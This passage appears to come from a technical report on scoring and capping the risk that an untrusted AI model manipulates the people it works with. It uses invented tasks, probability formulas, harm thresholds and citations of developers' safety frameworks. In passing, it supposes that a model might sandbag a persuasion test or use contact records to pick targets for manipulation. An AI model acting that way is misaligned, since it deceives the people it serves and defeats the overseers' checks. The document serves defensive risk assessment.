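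An aide also makes the executives' decisions less independent. Suppose the aide has a 40 percent chance of adopting the memo's conclusion. If the aide adopts it, each executive has an independent 20 percent chance of approving; otherwise, nobody approves. Each executive's overall chance is 8 percent, slightly below the 10 percent assumed for those who read the memo themselves. If any one of the three executives can approve, the chance of approval falls from 27 percent to about 20 percent. If all three must agree, it rises from 0.1 percent to 0.32 percent, because one persuaded aide influences all of them.

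The aide can't approve anything and would get a low authority rating based on job title. But the aide's advice affects a decision that could do 100,000 units of harm, so the scorer should include the aide in the chain leading to that decision but count the harm only once.

The chatbot's users may also repeat what it tells them. If each person the model moves goes on to move $r$ others on average, and those people do the same, the expected total is

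$$np(1 + r + r^2 + \dots) = \frac{np}{1-r}$$

as long as $r$ is below 1 and the audience is large. With $r$ at 0.1, the total rises by 11 percent, and with $r$ at 0.5 it doubles. The persuasion trials measured only the people who took part in the conversations, so they give no value for $r$.

In a close-knit team, $r$ could be much higher. If one engineer in task A decides that a safety test is broken and says so in a meeting, most of the 200 may believe it. In that case the formula no longer applies, and the scorer should treat the team as one person with the authority of all its members.

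## Adding, multiplying or calculating a probability

To get one figure per task, a scorer can add or multiply the ratings for channel, contact time, authority and number of people. The scorer can also replace the ratings with quantities such as hours and probabilities, then calculate how likely a harmful act is and how much damage it would do. All three methods rank the voice assistant in task C as the riskiest, but each orders the other tasks differently.

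The table below shows the sums and products of invented ratings from 0 to 5. A channel rating of 0 means the model has no way to influence anyone.

| Task | Channel | Authority | Contact time | Number of people | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: pass/fail results | 0 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 11 | 0 |
| B: memo | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| C: voice assistant | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 13 | 60 |
| D: public chatbot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 |

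### Adding the ratings

An additive score is a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + w_3 r_3 + w_4 r_4$$

where each $r$ is a rating and each $w$ is the weight that the scorer gives it. The sums in the table use a weight of one throughout. They put task A second, above the memo and the chatbot, although its channel rating means that the model can't influence the engineers at all. High ratings for authority, hours and numbers make up for the missing channel.

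Changing the weights replaces one error with another. If the scorer gives the channel a weight of 0.6, authority 0.2, and contact time and number 0.1 each, Task A drops to last place with 1.6. But a voice assistant that nobody uses, with a 4 for its channel and a 0 for everything else, scores 2.4, the same as the memo.

Panchal's lecture *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, based on a textbook by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, gives a test for whether two factors can be added. A decision-maker compares two gambles that contain the same levels of both factors but pair them differently. One is a coin toss between a model that talks freely to powerful people and a model with no channel to powerless people. The other is a coin toss between a model that talks freely to powerless people and a model with no channel to powerful people. The factors can be added only if the decision-maker finds the two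 gambles equally good.

The gambles clearly aren't equally bad, because only the one that can pair a free channel with powerful people can lead to serious harm. A sum therefore can't represent how channel and authority combine, whatever the weights. Adding does suit harms that occur separately. If a chatbot could cost some users money and damage the health of others, the scorer should add the two expected harms.

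A sum can meet a weaker condition and still mislead about how much riskier one task is than another. The condition is that the trade-off between any two factors never depends on the levels of the others. According to *Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence* (2015), a sum can then represent the order of someone's preferences. But the order alone doesn't give meaning to the differences between scores. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) points out that some published applications justify a sum with this condition and never mention the further assumptions about strength of preference. A scorer who made the same mistake might think scores of 13 and 9 show a modest difference in risk, when one task could be a hundred times riskier than the other.

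Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, use a weighted sum to score 29 kinds of vulnerability in AI systems. With their default weights, the formula is

$$\text{score} = 0.35\,U + 0.15\,C + 0.15\,G + 0.10\,T + 0.10\,E + 0.15\,R$$

$$U = 1 - e^{-kLI}$$

where $L$ is a likelihood rating, $I$ is an impact rating and $k$ sets how steeply $U$ rises. The other five terms describe the setting: its social sensitivity, the level of governance, technical exposure, public exposure and the risk left after safeguards.

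In the example of a general-purpose assistant, those five terms add 0.438 to every vulnerability's score. Two vulnerabilities with a likelihood rating of 0 therefore score 0.438, while the highest score is only 0.770. The likelihood rating is based on how often a problem appears in an incident database. These two had two and three incidents, so a 0 here means rare rather than impossible. But the formula would also give 0.438 to a problem that could never happen.

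CORTEX also puts impact inside the exponential, where its effect levels off. Raising $L \times I$ from 0 to 5 adds 0.451 to $U$, but raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.041. Muhammad and colleagues say the curve makes the most severe combinations escalate, but their figures show the opposite. A probability should level off because it can't exceed one. Harm has no such upper limit, so severity should stay outside the exponential.

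### Multiplying the ratings

A multiplicative score is zero when any factor is zero, so task A and the unused voice assistant both score 0. *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) explains when someone's preferences permit such a score. Two factors are a preferentially independent pair if the trade-off between them doesn't depend on the levels of the rest. A factor is utility independent of the others if someone's attitude to gambles on it doesn't depend on the levels of the others. With three or more factors, preferences take either an additive or a multiplicative form if one factor is utility independent of the others and forms a preferentially independent pair with each of them.

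*Multiplicative Utility Functions* adds that the number of assumptions to check equals the number of factors, so four checks would be enough for a manipulation score with four factors. Each check requires considering at most two factors at once.

The two-factor case shows how the sum and the product are related. If each factor is utility independent of the other, then

$$u(y,z) = k_Y u_Y(y) + k_Z u_Z(z) + (1 - k_Y - k_Z)\,u_Y(y)\,u_Z(z)$$

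Here $u_Y$ and $u_Z$ run from 0 to 1, $k_Y$ is the overall value when $Y$ is at its top level and $Z$ at its bottom level, and $k_Z$ is the overall value when those levels are reversed. When $k_Y$ and $k_Z$ add up to one, the last term is zero, leaving a sum. As both approach zero, the formula approaches the product alone.

Let $Y$ be the channel, $Z$ the authority and $u$ how bad the task is. Then $k_Z$ is how bad it is for powerful people to be out of the model's reach, which is zero for manipulation. $k_Y$ is how bad it is for the model to talk freely to people who can do no harm, which is also zero if the score counts only harmful outcomes. Someone who thinks manipulation wrongs people even when it leads to no harm would set $k_Y$ above zero, and a plain product would no longer represent their view.

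So a product has the right form, but multiplying requires quantities, and ordinal ratings give only an order. A scorer could label the top level of authority 8 instead of 5 without learning anything new about the tasks. The memo's product would then rise from 10 to 16 and overtake the chatbot's 15. The additive score has the same problem, since the new label would change its totals for tasks A to D to 14, 12, 13 and 10 and put task A first.

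Engineers have met this problem in failure mode and effects analysis, a method for listing the ways a product or process could go wrong. A team rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) conclude in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* that this calculation is invalid, drawing partly on earlier criticism by Bowles.

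Multiplying three ratings from 1 to 10 can produce only 120 of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, and the highest product below 1,000 is 900. Ratings of 3, 8 and 8 give 192, as do ratings of 8, 3 and 8. If severity, the first rating, goes up by one step, the products become 256 and 216. The step from 3 to 4 therefore raises the calculated risk by a third and the step from 8 to 9 raises it by an eighth, although nobody has measured how much worse either step is.

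Shebl and colleagues also compared the failures that two hospital teams had listed for a pair of antibiotics with the hospitals' incident reports. Nine of the 22 relevant incidents were of a kind that neither team had listed, so better arithmetic wouldn't have helped with them. Seven of those nine involved missed doses.

*Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) describes an alternative now available to the car industry, a table introduced in a 2019 industry handbook that assigns a high, medium or low priority to each combination of ratings. A life-threatening failure that is easy to detect, with ratings of 10 for severity, 6 for probability and 2 for detection, has a risk priority number of 120. A barely noticeable fault that is very hard to detect, with ratings of 2, 6 and 10, has the same number. The table gives the dangerous failure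 a high priority and the trivial fault a low one.

A scorer could make such a table for manipulation and avoid arithmetic on ratings. Four factors with six levels each would give 1,296 combinations, so the scorer would have to merge levels to keep the work manageable. The table would show only which tasks to deal with first. Barsalou notes that a priority in the car industry's table doesn't measure the level of risk.

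A weighted geometric mean is a product in which each factor has its own power. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, use one in a public dashboard that grades models on the risks named in the EU code of practice. Their formula is

$$\text{score}(w) = s^{1-w}(100-c)^w$$

where $s$ is a safety score out of 100, $c$ is a measure of general capability and $w$ is the weight on capability. A higher score means a safer model.

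Suppose one hypothetical model scores 80 for safety and 60 for capability, and another scores 60 for safety and 20 for capability. The first leads by 80 to 60 when $w$ is 0, but trails by 57 to 69 when $w$ is 0.5. Emmerson and colleagues let users set $w$ with a slider because the choice can reorder the models and no experiment could show which setting is correct.

There is less room for choice with a task score. If twice as many people use the chatbot in the same way, its expected harm doubles, so the exponent on the number of people must be one. Raising each of the four ratings to the power of a quarter would leave the tasks in the same order as the plain product, but it would reduce the voice assistant's score from six times the memo's to about 1.6 times.

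Keeney's theorem is about preferences, and nobody prefers a channel or a number of hours for its own sake. These factors matter because they change the chance of harm. Keeney treats estimating uncertain outcomes and deciding how much they matter as separate steps in his outline of decision analysis. Channel, contact time and number of people belong in the estimate of outcomes, while severity describes how much those outcomes matter.

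### Multiplying probabilities

Multiplication needs no theory of preferences when the factors are probabilities and each one assumes that the previous event has happened. The chance that someone both receives a message and accepts it is

$$P(\text{receive and accept}) = P(\text{receive}) \times P(\text{accept} \mid \text{receive})$$

Chen and colleagues built their 2025 framework for political chatbots on these two steps, which they took from the political scientist John Zaller. In their first experiment, a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video each raised support for a policy on college tuition by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained five weeks later. To measure the receiving step, they ran adverts on Meta inviting people to chat. Of 8,253 people who saw a version offering a dollar for taking part, 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages.

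That is 0.9 percent of those who saw the advert. Multiplying this share by a lasting effect of 5 points gives about 4.4 votes per 10,000 people. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the advert to 130 million American adults would produce about 57,000 votes. If nobody answered the advert, the result would be zero however persuasive the chatbot was, whereas a weighted sum could still be above zero.

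They used the same two steps to compare costs:

| Method | Cost per conversation or viewing | Assumed lasting effect (pp) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, people recruited from a survey panel | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| Chatbot, advert offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, advert with no payment | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Ordinary campaign video | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |

The chatbots look cheaper mainly because Chen and colleagues assumed that a campaign video keeps only 1 percent of its experimental effect in the real world, where people can ignore it, while a chatbot keeps its full effect. The 1 percent was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked, and the median was 14 percent. With the median, a vote won by video would cost about $7 instead of $100, far less than a vote won by chatbot. Chen and colleagues say they chose a conservative figure. Still, changing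 one unmeasured factor reverses the comparison, and the same can happen with a manipulation score.

The second probability also has to describe the people who got through the first step. Chen and colleagues found from the transcripts that people who came from the adverts were less willing to engage with the chatbot than survey participants were, so 5 points may be too high for the advert group. An evaluator would make the same mistake in task B by measuring the memo's persuasiveness on people paid to read every line, then applying the result to executives who skim it.

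Risk models for AI apply the same rule to longer chains. Murray and colleagues break an attack into steps and ask experts for a most likely value and a range for each step. They warn that simple ways of combining such estimates often treat dependent events as independent. Touzet and colleagues make the same criticism of published attempts to quantify AI risk.

### Calculating expected harm

For each person, the scorer starts with the constant-hazard curve for contact time and adds the channel multiplier:

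$$p = 1 - e^{-\lambda m h}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the person does the harmful act because of the model, $\lambda$ is the chance per hour in a live text conversation, $m$ is the channel multiplier and $h$ is the number of hours. The formula follows from splitting the hours into very short intervals. In an interval of length $\Delta$, the person resists with probability $1 - \lambda m \Delta$. Multiplying these probabilities over $h$ hours gives $e^{-\lambda m h}$ as the intervals shrink, so $p = 1 - e^{-\lambda m h}$.

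The multiplier belongs inside the exponential because a weak channel slows the model down but doesn't protect anyone permanently. At 1 percent per hour, the curve gave a 91 percent chance after 240 hours. Multiplying that result by 1.2 for voice would give a probability of 109 percent, while putting the multiplier inside the exponential gives 94 percent.

Epidemiologists use a formula of the same shape, the Wells–Riley equation, for airborne infections. *Optimization of cabin seating arrangement strategies based on the Wells–Riley risk theory* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) applies it to aircraft cabins. The exponent multiplies exposure time by a mask factor, which corresponds to the channel and runs from 0 for a mask that blocks everything to 1 for no protection.

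The precedent is better evidence for the shape of the curve than for its accuracy. On one flight with 16 confirmed or suspected infections, Liu and colleagues' model marked 15 passengers as high risk, but only seven of them were among the 16. Liu and colleagues also had estimates of how infectious similar diseases are, whereas nobody has an equivalent estimate of $\lambda$ for harmful acts.

The scorer then multiplies the audience formulas by the severity $S$ to get the expected harm, which is $S \times [1 - (1-p)^n]$ if one act causes the whole harm and $S \times np$ if the harm grows with every person who acts. These formulas are valid if the hourly chance stays constant, people respond independently and everyone in the group could do about the same damage.

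The hours and numbers of people in the next table come from the invented tasks, and the other inputs are also invented. The hourly chance $\lambda$ is 0.0001, or 0.01 percent. One unit of severity here equals 1,000 of the units used when choosing the outcome, so the harm from a bad approval in task B is unchanged.

| Task | $m$ | Hours | Chance per person | Combined over people | $S$ | Expected harm |
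|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: pass/fail results | 0.0001 | 20 | 0.00002% | 0.004% chance of at least one act | 100 | 0.004 |
| B: memo | 0.7 | 3 | 0.021% | 0.063% chance of at least one approval | 100 | 0.063 |
| C: voice assistant | 1.2 | 240 | 2.8% | 2.8% chance | 10 | 0.28 |
| D: public chatbot | 1 | 0.5 | 0.005% | 5 people expected | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The voice assistant comes first again. The memo is now second, although it came last in the sum and third in the product. It moved up because its severity is 10,000 times that of the chatbot users, whereas its authority rating of 5 was only five times their rating of 1. Its lead over the chatbot is small, and slightly different inputs would reverse it.

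Task A's lowest ranking depends on a single guess, the multiplier of 0.0001, which was chosen to match the channel rating of 0. That is a hundredth of the 0.01 suggested earlier for a pass/fail signal. With 0.01, task A has an expected harm of 0.4, the highest of the four. It ranks above the memo once the multiplier exceeds about 0.0016, and above the voice assistant once it exceeds about 0.007. Because 200 people could each do severe damage, even a very weak channel can make the task risky.

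Task C ranks first only because of its long contact time. If hours beyond the tenth add no risk, its expected harm falls from 0.28 to 0.012, below both the memo and the chatbot. Task A's expected harm halves to 0.002, and the other two tasks' scores don't change because nobody spends ten hours with their output.

The approval rule matters even more for task B. The table assumes that any one of the three executives can approve the deployment. If two have to agree and the model has to sway each one independently, the formula for majority rule gives an expected harm of about $100 \times 3p^2$. With $p$ at 0.00021, that is 0.000013, nearly 5,000 times lower than the 0.063 when one approval is enough. But if there is a 60 percent chance that a second executive follows the first, as in the earlier example of two signatures, the expected harm is at least 0.00021 × 0.6 × 100, or about 0.013, which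 is nearly a thousand times the figure for independent executives.

The chatbot's result depends on treating all 100,000 users as people with little authority. Suppose ten of them could do as much damage as the executives. Those ten would contribute 10 × 0.00005 × 100, or 0.05, to the expected harm, as much as everyone else combined. Task D's expected harm would double to 0.10 and exceed the memo's.

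If the scorer counts encounters that touch a relevant decision instead of hours, which suits the channel multipliers better, the formula becomes

$$p = 1 - e^{-qmk}$$

where $k$ is the number of encounters and $q$ is the chance of the harmful act per live text conversation. Let $q$ be 0.1 percent and the operator discuss access 60 times, as before, while each executive reads the memo once and each chatbot user has one conversation. The voice assistant then scores 0.69, the memo 0.21 and the chatbot 1.0. The chatbot comes first because half an hour now counts as a full encounter. If only one conversation in ten touches a decision that could cause harm, the chatbot falls to 0.1 and the memo is second again. A sample of real conversations would settle this better than any argument about the formula.

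When the probabilities are small and one person can cause the harm, the expected harm is very close to a plain product:

$$\lambda \times m \times h \times n \times S$$

A scorer can therefore add the ratings, if each one is the logarithm of a quantity. The scorer can leave out $\lambda$, which is the same for every task. The product for the voice assistant is then 1.2 × 240 × 1 × 10 = 2,880, and its logarithm to base 10 is 3.5. The memo gets 2.8, the chatbot 2.7 and task A 1.6. These scores put the tasks in the same order as the table of expected harm, and a difference of one point now means ten times the risk. The shortcut fails if a factor is zero, if the probabilities become large or if two people have to act together.

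### Where the model's ability enters

Persuasive ability has no symbol of its own in these formulas because it is part of $\lambda$. To separate it, a scorer can write

$$\lambda = a \lambda_0$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the hourly chance for a reference model and $a$ is the new model's ability relative to that model. If trials give the reference model an effect of 10 percentage points and the new model an effect of 20, $a$ is 2. This assumes that the chance of a harmful act rises in proportion to the effect in the trial, which nobody has shown. A discount for an expert audience would multiply $\lambda$ in the same way, but only for that audience.

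Doubling $a$ raises the expected harm of tasks A to D to 0.008, 0.13, 0.56 and 0.10, so every task is about twice as risky and the order stays the same. Ability therefore matters much less than the other factors when comparing tasks that would all use one model. In an opinion-shift test in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the average shift ranged from 2.69 for GPT-5.2 to 5.21 for Gemini 3 Pro, a factor of just under two. That report defines persuasion to include shifts in the opinions of models as well as people, so this is only a rough guide to how much ability varies. By comparison, contact time differs by a factor of 480 between the chatbot and the voice assistant, and severity by a factor of 10,000 between the chatbot and the memo.

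A model's ability matters more when someone has to decide whether a particular task is safe enough to run. A task whose expected harm is acceptable with one model may be unacceptable with its successor.

The order can change if ability rises enough. When $\lambda$ reaches about 1.7 percent per hour, the operator in task C is almost certain to give way, so that task's expected harm can't rise much above 10. The memo's expected harm can still rise, and it moves into first place. Ability also has a larger effect when two people must both be persuaded. With independent executives and a two-person rule, doubling $a$ roughly quadruples the expected harm of task B, because the formula contains $p^2$.

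The calculations above assume that the model is certain to try to manipulate someone. A scorer with evidence for a lower probability should multiply the final result by it, and leave $\lambda$ unchanged, because the model's goals probably stay the same from one hour to the next. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 percent per hour, which gives the operator a 94 percent chance of giving way to a model that tries. If there is a 1 percent chance that the model tries, the overall chance is 0.94 percent. Multiplying $\lambda$ by 1 percent instead would give 2.8 percent, because it would treat every hour as a fresh chance for the model to turn hostile.

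A change in order would more likely come from stronger models improving more in some channels than in others. Chen and colleagues suggest that tests with single messages may underestimate models, since a conversation lets a model respond to a person's concerns. They cite Hackenburg and colleagues, who found diminishing returns to model size for single political messages. In the Levers experiments, conversation's advantage over a static message was somewhat larger for GPT-4.5 than for GPT-4o, which fits this pattern, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

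If a new model were only 26 percent more persuasive in live text and no better at writing memos, the chatbot's expected harm would rise from 0.05 to 0.063, equal to the memo's. The memo's multiplier, which is relative to live text, would fall from 0.7 to about 0.56. A scorer who kept the old multiplier would raise the memo's score too and miss the change. Each new model therefore needs trials with both memos and conversations.

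## Setting thresholds

An organisation can decide which of its scored tasks to run by setting a threshold, the score at which it refuses a task or adds precautions. The examples below use a limit of 0.05 on expected harm, on a scale where a bad approval in task B does 100 units of harm. A task that would do 100 units of harm if it went wrong is exactly at the limit if the chance of that is one in 2,000, assuming the model tries to manipulate people.

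### Three designs

The simplest design is one limit on the total score. With the earlier inputs, task A (0.004) passes easily and the chatbot passes exactly at the limit, while the memo (0.063) and the voice assistant (0.28) fail. The team behind a failed task can choose which factor to reduce. But a low enough probability can offset any severity. A task with a 0.0004 percent chance of causing 10,000 units of harm scores 0.04 and passes, even though that harm would be a hundred times worse than a bad approval in task B.

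A limit on each factor avoids this and doesn't require an estimate of $\lambda$, the hourly chance of a harmful act. Suppose an organisation refuses any task with a channel multiplier above 1, more than 40 hours per person, more than 10,000 people or a severity above 50. It would refuse all four tasks, including task A, which has by far the lowest score. Tasks A and B exceed the severity limit, task C exceeds the limits on channel and hours, and task D reaches too many people.

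Raising each limit until all four tasks pass would be worse, because it would also allow a voice assistant that spends 240 hours with each of 100,000 people, any of whom could release an unsafe system. That assistant's expected harm is about 100 units, or 2,000 times the limit on the total.

The third design tests the model's persuasive ability first and scores the task only if the model is persuasive enough to worry about. Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* defines a "gate" as the point past which a particular actor could bring about a particular harm. By that definition, each harm needs its own gate, but an ability test applies the same one to every task.

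Suppose the gate is set at an effect of 5 percentage points in a persuasion trial, and the earlier value of $\lambda$ describes a model with an effect of 10 points. A model with an effect of 4 points is below the gate, so all four tasks go ahead unscored. But if risk is proportional to ability, the voice assistant's expected harm is 0.11, more than twice the limit.

| Task | Expected harm | One limit of 0.05 | Limit on each factor | Ability test first, 4-point model |
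|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: pass/fail results | 0.004 | Passes | Fails on severity | Passes unscored |
| B: memo | 0.063 | Fails | Fails on severity | Passes unscored |
| C: voice assistant | 0.28 | Fails | Fails on channel and hours | Passes unscored |
| D: public chatbot | 0.05 | Just passes | Fails on number of people | Passes unscored |

The gate would have to be about 1.7 points to keep task C within the limit. Even random laypeople had a larger effect than that in the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, so almost any capable model would exceed the gate and need a task score anyway. The ability test saves work mainly with small models that can barely hold a conversation. An untrusted model might also deliberately underperform to pass it.

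A limit on the total score, combined with a separate ceiling on severity, is probably the best of these options. Senior staff would have to decide on any task above the ceiling, however low its total score. Ability tests would still feed into the score and show when it needs updating.

### Limits that developers and regulators use

Published limits mostly apply to models, not single tasks. Google added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The April 2026 version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm if nobody took precautions. A model reaches the level for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes situations,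 and if this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm beyond what would happen without generative AI. Google DeepMind calls this level exploratory and does not quantify "severe".

A model could reach a critical level before its next full assessment, so Google DeepMind also sets an earlier alert threshold. When a model crosses that threshold, staff examine how close it is to the critical level and plan a response. The company can still publicly release a model that reaches the critical level, but it must first write a safety case, an argument that its precautions have made the risk acceptable.

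Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concludes that Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the manipulation level. In a trial with 610 people, the model changed beliefs and behaviour more than flashcards did on most measures, but its effect did not differ significantly from Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Google DeepMind says the results were not near the alert threshold. The report doesn't give the size of effect that would have triggered the alert, so readers can't judge how close the results came.

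Google DeepMind also applies a safety margin to allow for the limits of its tests and its understanding of how harm could happen. If it can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it labels the model as possibly having reached it and takes the same kind of precautions as if it had. It initially did this with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think for the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons level, then concluded after further analysis that the model had not reached that level. Someone scoring tasks could apply the same rule and treat a task as over the limit until the evidence shows otherwise.

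The Gemini 3 Pro result is now a year old. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) devotes about 14 pages to manipulation, compared with about three for Gemini 3 Pro. Anyone scoring a task for Gemini 4 Argon should start from its assessment.

Even an up-to-date capability level would be a poor guide to some of the four tasks. Google DeepMind treats manipulation as misuse by a person using the model to manipulate others, and it requires a review of misuse safeguards only for releases outside the company. If Google's own executives read the memo in task B, the task would instead come under the rules for misaligned models. Those rules cover high-risk internal uses, and Google DeepMind lists "decision sabotage" among the threats it considers, but the tests for those threats measure stealth and situational awareness, not persuasion. Google DeepMind also says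 in the framework that small, private deployments may be much less risky than large, public ones, but that assumption would be wrong for a memo to three powerful readers.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign it to define measurable risk tiers for harmful manipulation, based mainly on what the model can do. They must also explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, leave a safety margin for uncertainty, and not proceed if the risk is unacceptable. Each developer sets its own limit. Some developers assess manipulation under their own frameworks. For example, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers it alongside weapons and cybersecurity.

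OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories and allowed the release only of models rated medium or lower after safeguards. The April 2025 revision removed persuasion. It covered only risks that met several criteria, including that the harm be severe (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

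OpenAI's reasoning suits the chatbot in task D better than the memo in task B. The chatbot's harms are small and spread over many people, whereas a single signature in task B could do immediate and irreversible damage.

### Turning the limit into hours

A company deciding how long its operator may work with the voice assistant needs a limit in hours. For one operator, expected harm is about $\lambda m h S$, where $m$ is the channel multiplier, $h$ the hours and $S$ the severity. If $L$ is the limit, the most hours allowed are

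$$h_{\max} = \frac{L}{\lambda m S}$$

For task C, this gives

$$h_{\max} = \frac{0.05}{0.0001 \times 1.2 \times 10} \approx 42 \text{ hours}$$

The operator could therefore work with the assistant for about one week instead of six. To keep all six weeks, the company could reduce the severity from 10 to about 1.7, for example by no longer letting the operator grant the most dangerous permissions on their own.

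Replacing the operator every week would not help if each replacement could grant the same permissions. Six operators with 40 hours of contact each create about the same total risk as one operator with 240 hours, unless the risk per hour rises as trust builds.

If hours beyond the tenth add no risk, the assistant stays under 0.05 and needs no limit on hours. A limit on conversations about access may be more useful. At the 0.1 percent chance per live text conversation assumed earlier, the operator could have four such conversations before reaching 0.05, far fewer than the 60 expected over six weeks. The company could send requests for access to a colleague who doesn't work with the assistant and leave the operator free to use it for everything else.

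### When the model changes

If a new model has twice the measured ability, the operator's limit falls from 42 hours to about 21, and the chatbot no longer passes even though the task hasn't changed. Each new model therefore requires new scores, but most of the earlier work can be reused because the audience and planned hours stay the same.

A model can also change partway through a task. Suppose the operator has worked with the old model for 30 hours when the supplier replaces it with one that is twice as persuasive. Those hours have used 0.036 of the 0.05 allowed. The remaining 0.014 is enough for just under six hours with the new model.

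Developers don't run a full assessment of every version. Google DeepMind fully assesses a new version only if the model has gained enough capability to undermine the earlier case for accepting its risk. To judge this, it looks at features such as the model's size and its results on general benchmarks, and may also run lighter forms of its risk tests. General benchmarks could miss an improvement in persuasion, so an organisation that relies on a score should ask its supplier to announce new versions, and should run at least a small persuasion test on each one before continuing to rely on the score.

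### How limits fail

Small changes in the inputs can reverse a decision near the limit. The chatbot passes with 100,000 users and fails with 101,000, though the risk is almost the same. The severity scale causes larger jumps because each step is a factor of ten. A scorer who rates a bad approval at 100 gets an expected harm of 0.063 for the memo, while one who rates it at 10 gets 0.0063.

Using two limits with a review zone between them reduces the effect of small scoring errors. An organisation could accept tasks below 0.02, refuse those above 0.2, and require a second scorer and extra precautions for the rest. Task A would pass, task C would fail, and the memo and the chatbot would go to review. A small error could still move a task into or out of review, but it could not move one straight from refusal to acceptance.

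Teams can also adjust the inputs until their task passes. If the team behind the memo writes that each executive will spend two hours reading it instead of three, expected harm falls from 0.063 to 0.042. Two hours is a reasonable guess, so nobody has to lie. The organisation can make this harder by having someone outside the team do the scoring and by taking hours and permissions from records where possible. It can also check whether many of its tasks score between 0.045 and 0.05 and hardly any between 0.05 and 0.055. If so, teams are probably adjusting their inputs to stay under the limit.

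Google DeepMind sets its own alert thresholds, and its framework allows staff to update one after a model crosses it if they judge that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think crossed the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Gemini 3 Pro did not cross it under the revised framework, even though it did better than Deep Think on one set of biology tests. Google DeepMind says the revision matches real-world harm more closely, and it kept its precautions in place. It may well be right, since early thresholds are partly guesses, but a company that changes a threshold after a model or task has crossed it should publish the old result next to the new one, so that others can see how much of the improvement comes from the change.

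### Splitting a task

Task C fails as a single job of 240 hours. If the company divides it into six jobs of 40 hours, each has an expected harm of 0.048 and passes, but together they carry the same risk as the single job. This can happen without any intent to evade the limit, because companies often plan work a week at a time.

A running total for each person solves this. Every time someone works with an untrusted model, the company adds the expected harm from that contact to the person's total. After the first job, the operator's total is 0.048. The second would raise it to 0.096, so the company has to refuse the job or reduce its risk. The total also covers contact with other models. Expected harm is a better unit than hours, because an hour of reading test results is much less risky than an hour of conversation.

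The total is a budget and doesn't measure how risky the next hour is. If the hourly risk is constant and the operator has done nothing harmful in the first 40 hours, the next 40 add another 0.048, as they would for someone new. The organisation therefore has to choose a period for the budget. A rolling year is reasonable, since the models' effect on attitudes in the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues had mostly faded after ten months. Resetting the total every January instead would allow the operator 42 hours in December and another 42 immediately afterwards.

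Totals per person don't reveal the full risk of tasks that teams divide between people. Six operators with 40 hours each would all stay under the limit. So would the users of ten chatbots with 10,000 users each, although the ten chatbots together pose the full risk of task D. The organisation also needs a total for each decision that a model might influence, and another for everything the organisation offers the public.

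Keeping these records takes time and reduces privacy. If 500 employees each spend two minutes a day logging their contact with models, that takes about 17 working hours a day, roughly the work of two full-time employees. Login records take less effort and work well for chat and voice, but they don't show who read a printed memo or heard about it from an aide. Totaling each person's contact with a public chatbot would require identifying users across visits, which seems excessive when each user can do so little harm.

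The records would also show which employees have spent the most time with a model and what each of them can approve. A model could use that information to choose whom to manipulate, so it shouldn't have access to the records. The limit will also result in some lost work, because the operator who knows the assistant best will reach it first and a less experienced colleague will have to take over.

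### Who chooses the limit

Neither the people who gain from a task nor the people the model could persuade should decide how much risk is acceptable. The three executives in task B belong to both groups. If they set the limit, or grant exceptions to it after reading the memo, the model can influence the rule meant to protect them. A board committee or an outside reviewer who has no contact with the model would be a better choice. The chatbot's users, who bear most of the risk in task D, have no say unless a regulator represents them.

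It is easier to decide whether a score of 0.05 is acceptable when it is expressed as a concrete risk, such as a one in 2,000 chance of a bad approval, a one in 200 chance that an operator grants a dangerous permission, or five harmed users among 100,000. Expected harm also adds up across tasks. Forty tasks that each score 0.05 have a combined expected harm of 2 units, as much as a single task with a 2 percent chance of a bad approval. An organisation with many tasks should therefore set a total budget for expected harm first and divide it among them.

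Companies should weigh a task's benefits when deciding whether to approve it, but should leave them out of the risk score because they don't make the task less dangerous. Suppose the voice assistant is worth 0.1 units more to the company than the next best option, such as a human assistant, and its expected harm is 0.28 units if the model tries to manipulate the operator. The company gets the benefit whether or not the model tries, so the benefit equals the overall expected harm when the chance that the model tries is about 36 percent. A company that is confident the chance is far lower could reasonably approve an exception, as long as the task stays below the ceiling on severity.

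This comparison is fair only if the same people receive the benefit and bear the harm. If the operator's mistake would cut off other companies' customers, savings for the operator's employer are a poor reason to accept the risk.

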